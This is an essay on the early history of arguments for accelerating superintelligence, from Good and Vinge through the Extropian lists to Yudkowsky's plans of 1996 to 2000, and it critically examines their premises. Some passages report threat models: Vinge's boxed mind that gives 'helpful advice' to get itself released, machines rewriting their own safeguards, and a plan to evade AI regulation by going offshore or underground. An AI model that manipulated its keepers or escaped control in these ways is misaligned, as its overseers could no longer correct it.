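# Arguments for accelerating AI development to solve social problems, and their early history

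## The mailing lists, the Singularity and the basic terms

Advocates of accelerating artificial intelligence (AI) argue that people should build very advanced AI as soon as they can, because it would cure diseases, end poverty and perhaps abolish death, and people die every day that it does not exist. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, has given this argument a new audience. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, had already developed and attacked it on e-mail discussion lists in the second half of the 1990s. Its most forceful advocate there was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing about it as a teenager and later turned against it.

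The argument concerns superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Writers on the early lists often called such beings "Powers". In lecture slides on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the concept, Wilks (2019) points out that machines already beat people at arithmetic and chess and can land planes in fog, but that these narrow abilities don't make them superintelligent.

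### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, supplied the reasoning that makes superintelligence seem decisive. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess how later ones would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

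In the best-known paragraph of the paper, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again. The definition guarantees that the machine designs better than people do. It doesn't specify how large each later improvement would be or how long each would take, and Good wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" come.

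He added that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book on the dangers of AI, observes that people who quote the paragraph almost always omit this condition and the paper's opening sentence. The full argument, that humanity needs the machine soon and has to rely on the machine itself for the means of controlling it, is much less comfortable than the shortened version.

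Good (1959) had already written, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that handing science and technology over to machines could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. In a 1962 book chapter, which Barrat quotes, he took the end of disease for granted and listed it as the cause of a future problem, overpopulation. He gave the first of the talks on which the 1965 paper was based in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. Barrat suggests that Good, who had seen computing machines help to defeat Germany, hoped that a better machine might get the world out of the Cold War.

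By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In a biographical note that he wrote for an award but never read aloud, he said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, a review of Barrat's book, attributes the reversal to a different concern, that self-improving machines would amend their own programming and weaken any protocol that kept them friendly. Good may well have had this in mind, but in the lines that Gray and Barrat quote, he mentions only competition.

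### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, gave the event the name that the mailing lists adopted. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this a singularity because existing models of the future stop working at that point. He compared it to the gap between animals and humans. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas humans can work through "what if" questions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster than we do would open a comparable gap over us.

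Vinge listed four routes to the event:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the close coupling of people and machines, which he called intelligence amplification, was a much easier route than pure AI. He had hoped it would also be safer, but admitted he could not show this. He worried that amplifying individuals might create a sinister elite, and that humans have inherited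 from evolution a tendency toward deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack.

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never happen. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against machine minds. Some researchers also suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed. If so, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and progress in hardware would level off before any machine became conscious. But Vinge argued that if the Singularity is possible at all, it will happen, even if every government understands the threat and fears it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He argued from incentives, and the only ban he cited was fictional,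 from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

He also doubted that people could control a superhuman machine. He argued that a mind locked in a box but thinking a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models. He thought human extinction was possible, and perhaps not the worst case. In the best case, people would become their own successors and could achieve immortality, though a mind that lived indefinitely would have to grow until it had little in common with the person it started as. Humans would still have some influence over the starting conditions, like someone who sets off an avalanche.

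In the early debates, "the Singularity" usually meant the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the changes that follow. Later writers used the term more loosely, for the creation of that intelligence, the upheaval after it, or the point past which nobody can predict what will happen.

### Seed AI, nanotechnology and uploading

A seed AI is a program that starts below human level but can redesign itself repeatedly, becoming more intelligent each time. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) assumed that a seed AI would be the method used, and that it would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that is already better than every human designer, whereas a seed AI only needs to be good enough at improving itself, which makes the starting point seem much closer.

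Molecular nanotechnology means hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). List members discussed it both as a source of almost free goods and as a weapon, and they called war with such machines "nanowar". Uploading means copying or transferring a human mind into a computer, where it would no longer depend on an ageing body.

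### The Extropians and their principles

The people who took up these ideas most eagerly called themselves Extropians, after "extropy", a word coined as the opposite of entropy. Their leading figure was Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to California. The magazine *Extropy* first appeared in 1988. According to *The Subculture*, a chapter of *The Genesis Book*, More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, as the community grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. Several members took new names, and the group had its own handshake, which ended with the arms stretched towards the sky. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. In the institute's notice, *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) invited readers to challenge "entrenched dogmas" about the inevitability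 of death and of coercive government.

That pairing appears throughout the group's creed, *The Extropian Principles*. More (1998) called it absurd to meekly accept "natural" limits to the human lifespan, and backed biomedical research to understand and control ageing. The 1995 version went further and endorsed any plausible means of conquering death, including uploading and biostasis (preserving the body in the hope of later revival). The creed held that progress should have no end point and that growth did not need to be restrained. Both versions rejected coercion even for the supposed good of the whole, and the 1995 version blamed the state for such coercion.

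The Principles were less clear about speed than their tone suggests. More wrote that Extropians favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", and two sentences later that they favour "surging ahead". He did not single out AI, which comes tenth in a list of fifteen technologies that would speed up the transformation, after genetic engineering and virtual reality. He also warned that optimistically waiting for an outside force, "whether God, State, or even extraterrestrials", to solve human problems makes people passive. A reader could fairly apply that warning to the hope that a superintelligence will solve those problems, although an Extropian could reply that somebody has to build it first.

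### The lists and what survives of them

Perry Metzger started the Extropians e-mail list in 1991 and soon handed it over to others. Besides More, the regular writers who matter most to this history were these:

- Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist.
- Robin Hanson, an economist, who in 1998 organised a public examination of Vinge's essay that ended on the list, as Hanson (1998) records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.
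- Nick Bostrom, whom More thanked for comments on the 1998 Principles.
- Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer.
- A subscriber who signed as den Otter. A message of September 1998 that den Otter (1998), in *Singularity mailing list*, was discussing contains his plan in brief: acquire wealth "by any effective means" and set up a research facility for superintelligence.
- Yudkowsky.

The group stayed together. According to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, Hanson, Bostrom, Finney, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all contributed to the blog *Overcoming Bias* soon after Hanson launched it in 2006.

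The list was private for its first five years. More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*, explained that this was partly so subscribers could speak without their views getting back to an employer. The policy changed in the summer of 1996, and More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, announced a public web archive that was then a couple of weeks old. When Yudkowsky protested in June 1999 that the early messages had gone in the trash, More, in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax because he had kept practically all of them himself. But the public archives still begin in 1996, so they can show who defended the argument for haste from then on and what objections it met, but not who thought of it first.

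*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable public edition that appeared in March 2026, holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or 256,000 messages with those of the successor list. Few arguments about technology have such a full record of their early versions and the replies to them, whether or not those replies changed people's minds.

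Some subscribers to the Extropians list wanted a narrower focus. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) praised the list for its "concentrated future shock" but reported a repeated complaint that it spent too little time on what to do now. His new list was for Singularitarians, whom he defined in 2000 as people who think creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and work to bring it about. The SL4 list, which lasted longer, covered transhumanism, superintelligent AI and risks to human survival. Rice dates its first message to 6 February 2000.

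SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four". The name comes from Yudkowsky's scale of how much advanced technology a person can contemplate without fright or blind enthusiasm. In Nanotechnology Now's summary, level zero is the modern world, level two includes medical immortality and travel between the stars, level three is nanotechnology or human-equivalent AI, and level four is the Singularity. The list was for people already at level four. In his February 2002 announcement, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky asked for advanced topics rather than "rehashing the basics". Subscribers also shared warnings about the dangers of technology almost from the start. In March 2000 one forwarded a *Washington Post* report on a computer scientist's warning that new technologies might cause something like human extinction, and the copy survives in a reply by Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*.

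### Three claims that often run together

Much of the later dispute is easier to follow if one separates three claims: that AI will bring great benefits, that it should come sooner rather than later, and that nobody should be allowed to force its developers to slow down.

A person can believe in the benefits of AI without wanting to rush its development, just as they can expect a new vaccine to save millions of lives and still want the trials finished before it is released. Someone who argues for haste must also believe that the harm from waiting would outweigh the gain, either because people will die in the meantime or because some other danger will arrive first. Good's opening sentence in 1965 is an argument from danger, not from lives lost to delay.

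Wanting faster AI development doesn't rule out coercion either. A government that wanted superintelligence quickly could tax its citizens to pay for a crash programme, which would violate the Extropian Principles. A libertarian who expected no benefit from AI could still consistently oppose banning it. The Principles combine a belief in the technology's benefits with a ban on compulsion. They don't specify how fast it should be developed, so a company could voluntarily pause to test its system without violating them.

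Vinge fits none of these positions. He thought the best outcome might include immortality, but he admitted that he would sometimes prefer to watch the Singularity from a thousand years away, and he did not recommend rushing towards it. He also denied that a ban could work. This is a prediction, so the history of actual bans could count against it, whereas More's moral objection to coercion would apply even to a ban that worked perfectly.

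## The argument for reaching superintelligence as fast as possible, 1996 to 2000

Yudkowsky, who read Vinge as a teenager, urged people to hurry towards the Singularity, whereas Vinge had only predicted it. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading a passage on page 47 about the point where existing models of the future break down. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

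In 1996, aged seventeen, Yudkowsky published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it in *Sites*, a mailing-list message of 18 November, as an attempt to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans (Yudkowsky, 1996). The essay explained why discussing life after the Singularity was futile, and it offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

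These two ideas are hard to reconcile. If nobody can understand what lies beyond the Singularity, it is unclear how anyone could know that it is worth hurrying towards. The word "interim" suggests he reasoned that people who don't know what life is for can at least create a mind able to find out. He made this reasoning explicit in 2000, when he wrote that if humanity is too young a species to understand the ultimate grounds for its choices, nothing is left but "the appreciation of intelligence". That might persuade someone who cares most about finding the right answer, but it is less convincing for someone who mainly wants to survive.

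The 1996 message also announced a guide to enhancing human intelligence with existing technology, so he was then interested in enhanced humans as well as machines. By 2000 he considered AI the best candidate for creating the Singularity, whereas Vinge had thought that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier.

By September 1998 Yudkowsky thought he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong. He had been sure that the Powers would be ethical, and that this guaranteed his survival and his promotion to a Power. He still believed they would be ethical but no longer that humans would survive, and he had come to accept extinction as a possible consequence. But he reported that his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent. He had therefore kept his recommendation after abandoning one of the main reasons he first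 gave for it, so any assessment of it has to consider what else supported it.

### Why not wait?

Yudkowsky gave the fullest early statement of his reasons in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). He published the first version on 1 January 2000 and revised the text until April 2001. The revised edition therefore refers to Friendly AI, his later term for an AI whose designers make it benevolent to humans, and those remarks don't show what he thought in the 1990s.

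He began by writing that some 150,000 people die every day and that most of the others lead lives of "quiet desperation". He then listed thirteen evils alphabetically, from child abuse and cruelty through old age and poverty to torture and tyranny. He wrote that he could accept that they existed because he was working to stop them: "All of it. Permanently." In the next paragraph he added that this was not a promise and could never be one. He wanted unhappy people to know that there was hope and that somebody was working on the problem.

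The thirteen evils are of very different kinds. More knowledge and cheaper labour might cure old age or illiteracy. But people inflict tyranny and child abuse on one another, so ending these permanently would require something able to overrule the people responsible. Yudkowsky wrote of technologies that could crush human stupidity "like an eggshell", a description of their power that doesn't explain how anyone would use it against a tyrant.

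Yudkowsky thought the size of the benefit should make little difference to what people did. Someone who expected only very fast economic growth, enough to end poverty and hunger, should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expected every human to be uploaded into a private paradise. This is reasonable only if the two people expect the same risks. Yudkowsky considered it possible that a superintelligence would break people up for their atoms, a danger that an economic boom doesn't pose.

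He also expected the benefits to reach everyone. He thought the forces involved would be so large that individual differences in talent or ideology would not affect who gained. He admitted that this was only his "personal opinion about the way the Universe works", but he built part of it into his definition of a Singularitarian, who had to be willing to share the fate of the majority. This excluded anyone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind.

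His case for speed came in a separate passage, about survival. Humanity's best chance, he wrote, lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible". He supported this in four steps:

1. Creating a greater intelligence is a natural stage in the life of any intelligent species. If humanity lasts another thousand years, somebody will do it, whatever safeguards are in place.
2. A young species can destroy itself first, most probably through nanowar. People can choose only whether a superweapon or a superintelligence arrives first, and an intelligence can at least have a conscience.
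3. Delay would leave the species with the same basic options, and it would condemn many people now alive to die of old age. "All four of my grandparents are alive," he wrote, and he wanted them to stay that way.
4. Any long delay would require coercion, which would make the eventual outcome worse, for example by driving the work into secrecy.

The deaths come third, in his answer to someone who asked why humanity shouldn't leave the matter to a later generation. That answer works only if waiting would not improve the odds of a good outcome. If the odds would be the same in twenty years, his grandparents' deaths would be pure loss. But if researchers could use those years to learn how to build a safer machine, people would have to weigh the deaths against the added safety. He asserted that delay would not change the options, but gave no argument for it.

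The timescales also differ. Knowing that somebody will build a superintelligence within a thousand years does very little to settle whether anyone should try to build one within ten. To argue for the shorter timescale, he needed the danger from nanotechnology, the deaths, or both.

### A seed AI by 2010

On the same New Year's Day, Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, which was meant to turn the recommendation into a project. He called it an "interventionist timeline", a description of how to change the future rather than a forecast. It aimed for a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He chose these dates as the probable deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies, above all nanotechnology, not because he thought they were the most likely. He allowed that both fields might move more slowly, and wrote that "we" could not count on finishing by 2005 or on delaying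 until 2020.

The daily death toll would have given him another reason to prefer 2005 to 2010. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 270 million people would die in those five years. But a superintelligence built in 2005 would prevent all of those deaths only if it ended death on the day it arrived.

The message that announced the plan, which Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, sent out that day, described its central idea as using open-source development to "spark the creation of an AI industry". Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and improve. Yudkowsky believed that a true mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, so he wanted to spread the work among as many people as possible. The plan ran roughly as follows:

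- Volunteers would build a free core system for AI, which he called Aicore, much as others had built the Linux operating system. He thought the appeal of the project might attract enough programmers, since every true hacker "wants to code an AI and save the world", but he did not intend to rely on that, and so he wanted an industry as well.
- The first versions would help people write software, for instance by finding bugs and moving programs between operating systems. Humans have a visual cortex for seeing but nothing comparable for reading code, so a program specialised in code could help them a great deal.
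- Companies would adopt these tools to save money. Information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would be worth a fortune. In pursuit of profit they would improve the tools and run them on far more computers than any charity could afford.
- A small research team would use the results to build the seed AI itself and run it on rented supercomputers.

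Yudkowsky's main evidence that the early stages were feasible was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had performed well at tasks from playing games to designing computer chips. He called it the best existing example of a seed AI and thought that matching it would be enough to get started. Little else in the plan existed yet. He had more than half a megabyte of notes for Flare, the plan's new programming language, but no finished design, and he apologised for "aggravated vaporware", the promotion of software that nobody has written. The Flare project ended in 2003, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

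Yudkowsky expected many people to hate the idea. The easiest path, he wrote, would require rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley, politicians who did not interfere and no television fad about the Singularity, while the "citadels of technophobia" worried about something else. He doubted that these conditions would hold. He argued that somebody would spread the idea anyway, so its supporters should circulate favourable versions before the hostile ones.

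He argued that if governments tried to regulate AI, supporters should oppose the rules, or evade them if they passed. He suggested keeping copies of the work in several offshore locations and preparing to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. He proposed an anonymous network of contributors in case of a complete ban, because "we may need to go underground". He had already dropped the idea of running the final program across the Internet, largely because it would have been a tempting target for regulators and protesters.

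This advice lends some support to his claim that a ban would drive AI research into secrecy, since he was himself planning to conduct it in secret. It is harder to reconcile with his insistence that the Singularity belonged to all of humanity. He raised the ethical question of leaving "the average guy" out of the victory but called it "somewhat moot", reasoning that everyone would find out eventually. Finding out about the project would not, however, give people a say in it.

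The mailing list Yudkowsky created for Singularitarians in 1999 also set aside the question of whether to proceed. Its charter described members as people who wanted the Singularity "as fast as possible". It excluded discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle, along with most discussion of philosophy, ethics and morality. Yudkowsky called such questions "entirely legitimate" but referred them to the Extropians list. Prospective members needed to bring time, brains, influence or money. He expected to relax the standard of dedication for interested millionaires, since the movement seemed to have more brains than money. A specialised working list can reasonably have such rules, but they meant that the people most committed to hurrying had a forum where they were not supposed to discuss whether to hurry.

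### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky's plan called for a non-profit organisation that would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff once it had a major sponsor. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the organisation's founding, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to 27 July 2000. The founders were Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky, who was then twenty. On its tax forms from 2000 to 2006, the Institute gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

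Yudkowsky was blunter among fellow transhumanists. In September 2000 the artist Natasha Vita-More asked whether the Institute intended to do research on the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky (2000) replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that the analysis was now good enough to show that this was significantly more promising than any other available course of action, and that "time is valuable". When the Institute obtained tax-exempt status in 2001, it said its long-term purpose was to directly implement the Singularity (Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*).

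The Institute's website once said that the organisation existed to accelerate the Singularity "in order to hasten its human benefits". This is the clearest official statement of the early humanitarian argument for speed, but it may have been written after the Institute was founded. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, announced many new pages to replace an outdated introduction, including one on why people should work toward the Singularity. The aim of building a superintelligence, by contrast, is documented from the Institute's first weeks. The Institute later told a reader who asked about the sentence on human benefits that it no longer reflected the Institute's position.

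The founding also made much of the plan obsolete. In a note added to the text, Yudkowsky explained that a better understanding of seed AI might allow people to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. The Institute therefore did not intend to use open-source development, and the AI industry might be unnecessary. A private research team would do the work in three stages, with the older strategy as a fallback. This approach could be faster, but it would leave far fewer outsiders able to inspect the work or object to it.

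### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky spread the argument over several documents and never set it out as a numbered proof. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Superintelligence would solve disease, scarcity and other great problems, and would do so quickly (the benefit premise).
2. Postponing superintelligence costs the lives of those who die while waiting (the cost-of-delay premise).
3. Another technology will destroy humanity unless superintelligence comes first (the competing-danger premise).
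4. A superintelligence is likely enough to treat humans well, or to be right if it does not (the benevolence premise).
5. Slowing development is impossible, or does more harm than good (the no-safe-slowing premise).

The conclusion is that people should build superintelligence as fast as they can.

The conclusion doesn't require all five premises. One version, the argument of the four grandparents, is about saving lives and uses only the benefit, cost-of-delay and benevolence premises. The reasoning is that superintelligence would end death, people are dying now, and the machine would be willing to help, so each day gained saves lives. This version would still hold if nanotechnology were proved impossible.

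In the other version, the purpose of superintelligence is to prevent a catastrophe, not to cure disease. The superintelligence only has to be powerful enough to stop the rival technology from destroying everyone, and willing to do so. Yudkowsky's plan defined the goal in these terms, as at least one being of greater than human ability with enough power "to prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future". Good anticipated this version in 1965, when he remarked that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

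The catastrophe version also needs part of the no-safe-slowing premise, because it assumes that nobody can hold back nanotechnology. If governments could safely ban it, they could take their time over AI. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty and asked himself why he hadn't simplified his life by campaigning to delay nanotechnology. He answered with a rule against suppressing technologies, which he called Nonsuppression and applied to nanotechnology as well as AI.

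Both versions depend on benevolence, since a superintelligence that killed everyone would save no lives and would be no better than a nanowar. The second half of that premise, that the machine may be right even if it doesn't treat humans well, fits poorly with the rest of the argument. Someone who accepts human extinction for the sake of creating something better can still want superintelligence soon. But they can't also appeal to the 150,000 people who die each day, because those people would die in that outcome too.

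The no-safe-slowing premise is enough to support "do not ban it", which is a much weaker conclusion than "build it fast". A ban that only moved the research to secret laboratories would be a mistake even if superintelligence had nothing good to offer. An opponent of bans doesn't need the other four premises, which together imply that a ban that worked would be a disaster.

The premise that AI development cannot be safely slowed also does not, by itself, give anyone a reason to speed it up. Someone convinced that bans always fail could refuse to work on AI, or could spend their money on making it safer. To conclude that AI should be developed faster, they would also have to believe that speed saves lives, that something worse is coming, or that it matters who finishes first.

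### Where the premises are open to attack

A critic of the benefit premise can doubt that a shortage of intelligence keeps people sick and poor. Drug trials have to wait for the body to respond, and factories take time to build. Tyrants often stay in power even though many people know what is wrong. Someone who grants that a superintelligence would eventually solve these problems may still dispute the premise's claim that it would do so quickly.

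The cost-of-delay premise is open to the same doubts, because delay causes a death only if the machine would have prevented it. If hurrying made human extinction more likely, people would also face the moral question of how to weigh those who are dying now against everyone else alive and the far larger number who might live later.

A critic of the competing-danger premise can question whether nanotechnology would arrive first, and whether a superintelligence would prevent nanowar or invent the weapons sooner. The critic can also object that AI may be more dangerous than nanotechnology, in which case superintelligence is the wrong thing to race towards.

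The most basic doubt about the argument is whether a mind would become kinder as it became more intelligent, as the benevolence premise assumes. The fallback is that a machine that harmed humans might be right to do so, which raises a further dispute about whether any moral truth could oblige people to agree to their own destruction.

The no-safe-slowing premise combines two claims, that slowing AI is impossible and that it is harmful. An advocate has to support the first by explaining why governments that control other dangerous technologies would fail to control AI, and the second by comparing the likely results of delay and haste. Yudkowsky thought that suppressing the development of nuclear weapons would have been suicidal, but he favoured stopping their spread. He therefore accepted that some controls are worth having, and a critic can ask why none of them should apply to AI.

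## The early dispute over whether intelligence could solve problems quickly

In late November 1996, subscribers to the Extropians list were discussing what it would cost to revive cryonics patients, people whose bodies had been frozen after death. Yudkowsky answered that it would cost nothing, because revival would happen after the Singularity and "all costs at that point are effectively zero". This was the boldest form of the benefit premise, and it annoyed several people who shared most of his hopes.

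Sandberg replied on 2 December that he hated "this silly meme" and that it was "plain wishful thinking" to suppose nanotechnology, uploading or AI would solve every problem as soon as it arrived. He pointed out that in old pulp science fiction a lone inventor builds the first spaceship in his backyard, but the real one took thousands of engineers, scientists and workers. He also thought that repairing frozen cells would be hard, but that people could estimate from known science what it required, which nobody could do for the Singularity. He asked to see a well-researched paper on the Singularity.

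Forste (1996) gave the thread its name a few hours later with *Singularity-worship*, which referred to "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". Forste complained that subscribers did not agree on what the Singularity was, when it would happen or whether it would be good. He asked how many of them were contributing to free software projects.

### "They'll solve it in seconds"

Yudkowsky answered that evening by sorting problems into two classes. People had to solve "pre-Singularity" problems themselves, such as AI and the enhancement of human intelligence. They could leave "post-Singularity" problems, such as reviving frozen bodies, to smarter minds: "They'll solve it in seconds." He also classed the question of whether the Powers would be ethical as post-Singularity and answered it "of course", although the answer matters to anyone deciding whether to create them.

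As evidence, he described writing a program for Life, a simple simulation on a grid, at a time when he felt his abilities were impaired. He spent days on it, and it kept crashing. Once he had recovered, he removed the bugs and doubled its speed in about fifteen minutes. He asked readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times. But thinking takes up nearly all the time in debugging because the computer tests each idea immediately, and researchers can test few medical ideas that fast.

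Yudkowsky was also answering a charge that belief in the Singularity could easily turn people into passive members of a cult. It is uncertain who made the charge. Yudkowsky quoted it without naming its author and addressed his reply to "Lyle and More". The following August he credited it to Sandberg, adding "I believe", and Sandberg did not correct him, but the line is not in Sandberg's message of 2 December. More may well have written it. Another unattributed line in Yudkowsky's reply calls for "critical thinking, creativity, and hard work". On the same day, Finney agreed with "Max's general point" and suggested adding critical thinking to the Extropian Principles. Hanson (1996) quoted Finney's passage with approval in *Go "Old Farts" Go!*.

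### The passivity objection

Yudkowsky could not see how his view would lead anyone to inactivity, since he was urging people to create smarter minds as soon as possible. Peter McCluskey, another subscriber, supported him. He found the Singularity one of the most powerful motivators there was, because a sudden transition made it easier to imagine one person deciding whether friendly or hostile beings would dominate the future. Sandberg guessed that 95 per cent of people, if told that individuals could change the entire future, would instead be frightened and ask their politicians to make sure it never happened.

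McCluskey had admitted that the idea made him more complacent about a few things, including cryonics research. Eugene Leitl replied, "The harm's done, already." He said that very few scientists worked on freezing people without damage, and that even one more competent researcher would make a large difference. Leitl added that he was not doing such research himself. Paul Wakfer, who was doing it, suspected that Drexler's book on nanotechnology and now the Singularity had on balance hurt the field. Nobody had shown that anyone frozen by existing methods could be revived with their mind intact, and he thought it "insane" for people who wanted to see the future to leave that problem alone.

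The objection implied that if superintelligence arrived later than its enthusiasts expected, or took a long time to produce cures, people would die who might have survived had those enthusiasts worked on medicine or cryonics in the meantime. The value of working on superintelligence therefore depended on how quickly it would solve the problem.

In August 1997, Yudkowsky conceded in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* that Sandberg had been right about the psychology and that the idea of the Singularity could lead to passivity (Yudkowsky, 1997). A professor who was breeding more efficient chickens had read "Staring into the Singularity", liked it, and remarked that he might as well retire, since everything he did would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky asked whether feeding more people wouldn't help bring the Singularity about, and the professor agreed to carry on. Yudkowsky had previously found it incredible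 that anyone would react this way. Still, one professor who changed his mind after a single question is weak evidence for a figure of 95 per cent.

He asked the list how to present the idea better. Sandberg suggested telling people that their choices would affect which kind of Singularity they got, such as one in which a small elite left everyone else behind. That would have required discussing what came after the Singularity, which Yudkowsky considered futile.

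### Hanson's discussion of 1998

In the same thread, Yudkowsky and Damien Sullivan disagreed about how far intelligence could exceed the human level, though neither had a way to settle the question. Yudkowsky had inferred from the differences he saw between human minds that there must be minds far beyond any human. Sullivan replied that the curve might flatten out "at some universal point". He thought Powers might invent things much faster than people could, but that people might still understand the results.

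Hanson tried to organize a more disciplined debate. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen commented, Vinge responded, and then anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998, according to the introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

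In his own comment, Hanson attacked the claim that smarter minds would create still smarter ones at an ever faster rate. He wrote that some people imagine an engineer who redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter, then does it again a little faster, and so on. If the task never gets harder, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

"Staring into the Singularity" gave an example in which computers as capable as human researchers take two years to double computer speeds. Running twice as fast, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches four years, at which point the speed becomes infinite. But this happens only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each takes twice as much work as the one before, the extra speed cancels the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes two years. If each takes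 three times as much, the doublings take two years, then three, then four and a half, so progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

Hanson expected further improvements to get harder because people make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so later years of schooling add less. Factory workers improve quickly at a new task and then more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century, and computers had made engineers much more capable, but this had not accelerated Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. In a later passage, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply, Hanson applied the same reasoning to an AI with a list of ideas for improving its own code. Each idea would either fail or make the AI 10 per cent better. A better AI could test ideas sooner, but it would already have tried the most promising ones. Hanson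 did not show that the second effect must outweigh the first.

He also distinguished a one-time gain from a lasting change in the growth rate. When smarter or faster minds make calculation cheaper, the world's output jumps once, then grows no faster than before unless costs keep falling.

### What sets the pace of a cure

More, whose Principles favoured "surging ahead", was among the sceptics. He had no doubt that people would eventually build AI of human ability. But he argued that the world already had plenty of human-level minds, and cognitive scientists had not yet used theirs to make people much smarter. A very fast mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work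 around them. Going far beyond human intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. More preferred the word "Surge", and 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quoted him as still expecting one "which might trail off". Another commentator, Alexander Chislenko, remarked that a million times more memory and speed, applied to a program with an insect's intelligence, would produce "a lot of very fast insects".

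Experiments and institutions limit how much time faster thinking can save. Suppose a cure takes ten years to develop, three of them spent thinking and seven on laboratory work, trials and building factories. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the three years to about a day, which shortens the whole process by just under 30 per cent. Halving the time for the other steps would save more, 35 per cent, even if thinking got no faster. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the remaining fraction of the original time is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. Even infinitely fast thought can't bring this below 1 − *p*.

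Someone who expects rapid cures can reply that better thinking would also shorten the other steps. Drug developers run many trials of drugs that don't work, and a superintelligence might choose candidates so well that it needed far fewer trials. If it cut the seven years to seven months, the whole project would take about seven months. But researchers who want to know whether a treatment keeps people alive for five more years have to wait five years, unless they can trust some earlier sign or a simulation. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, included limits of this sort in a 2024 list.

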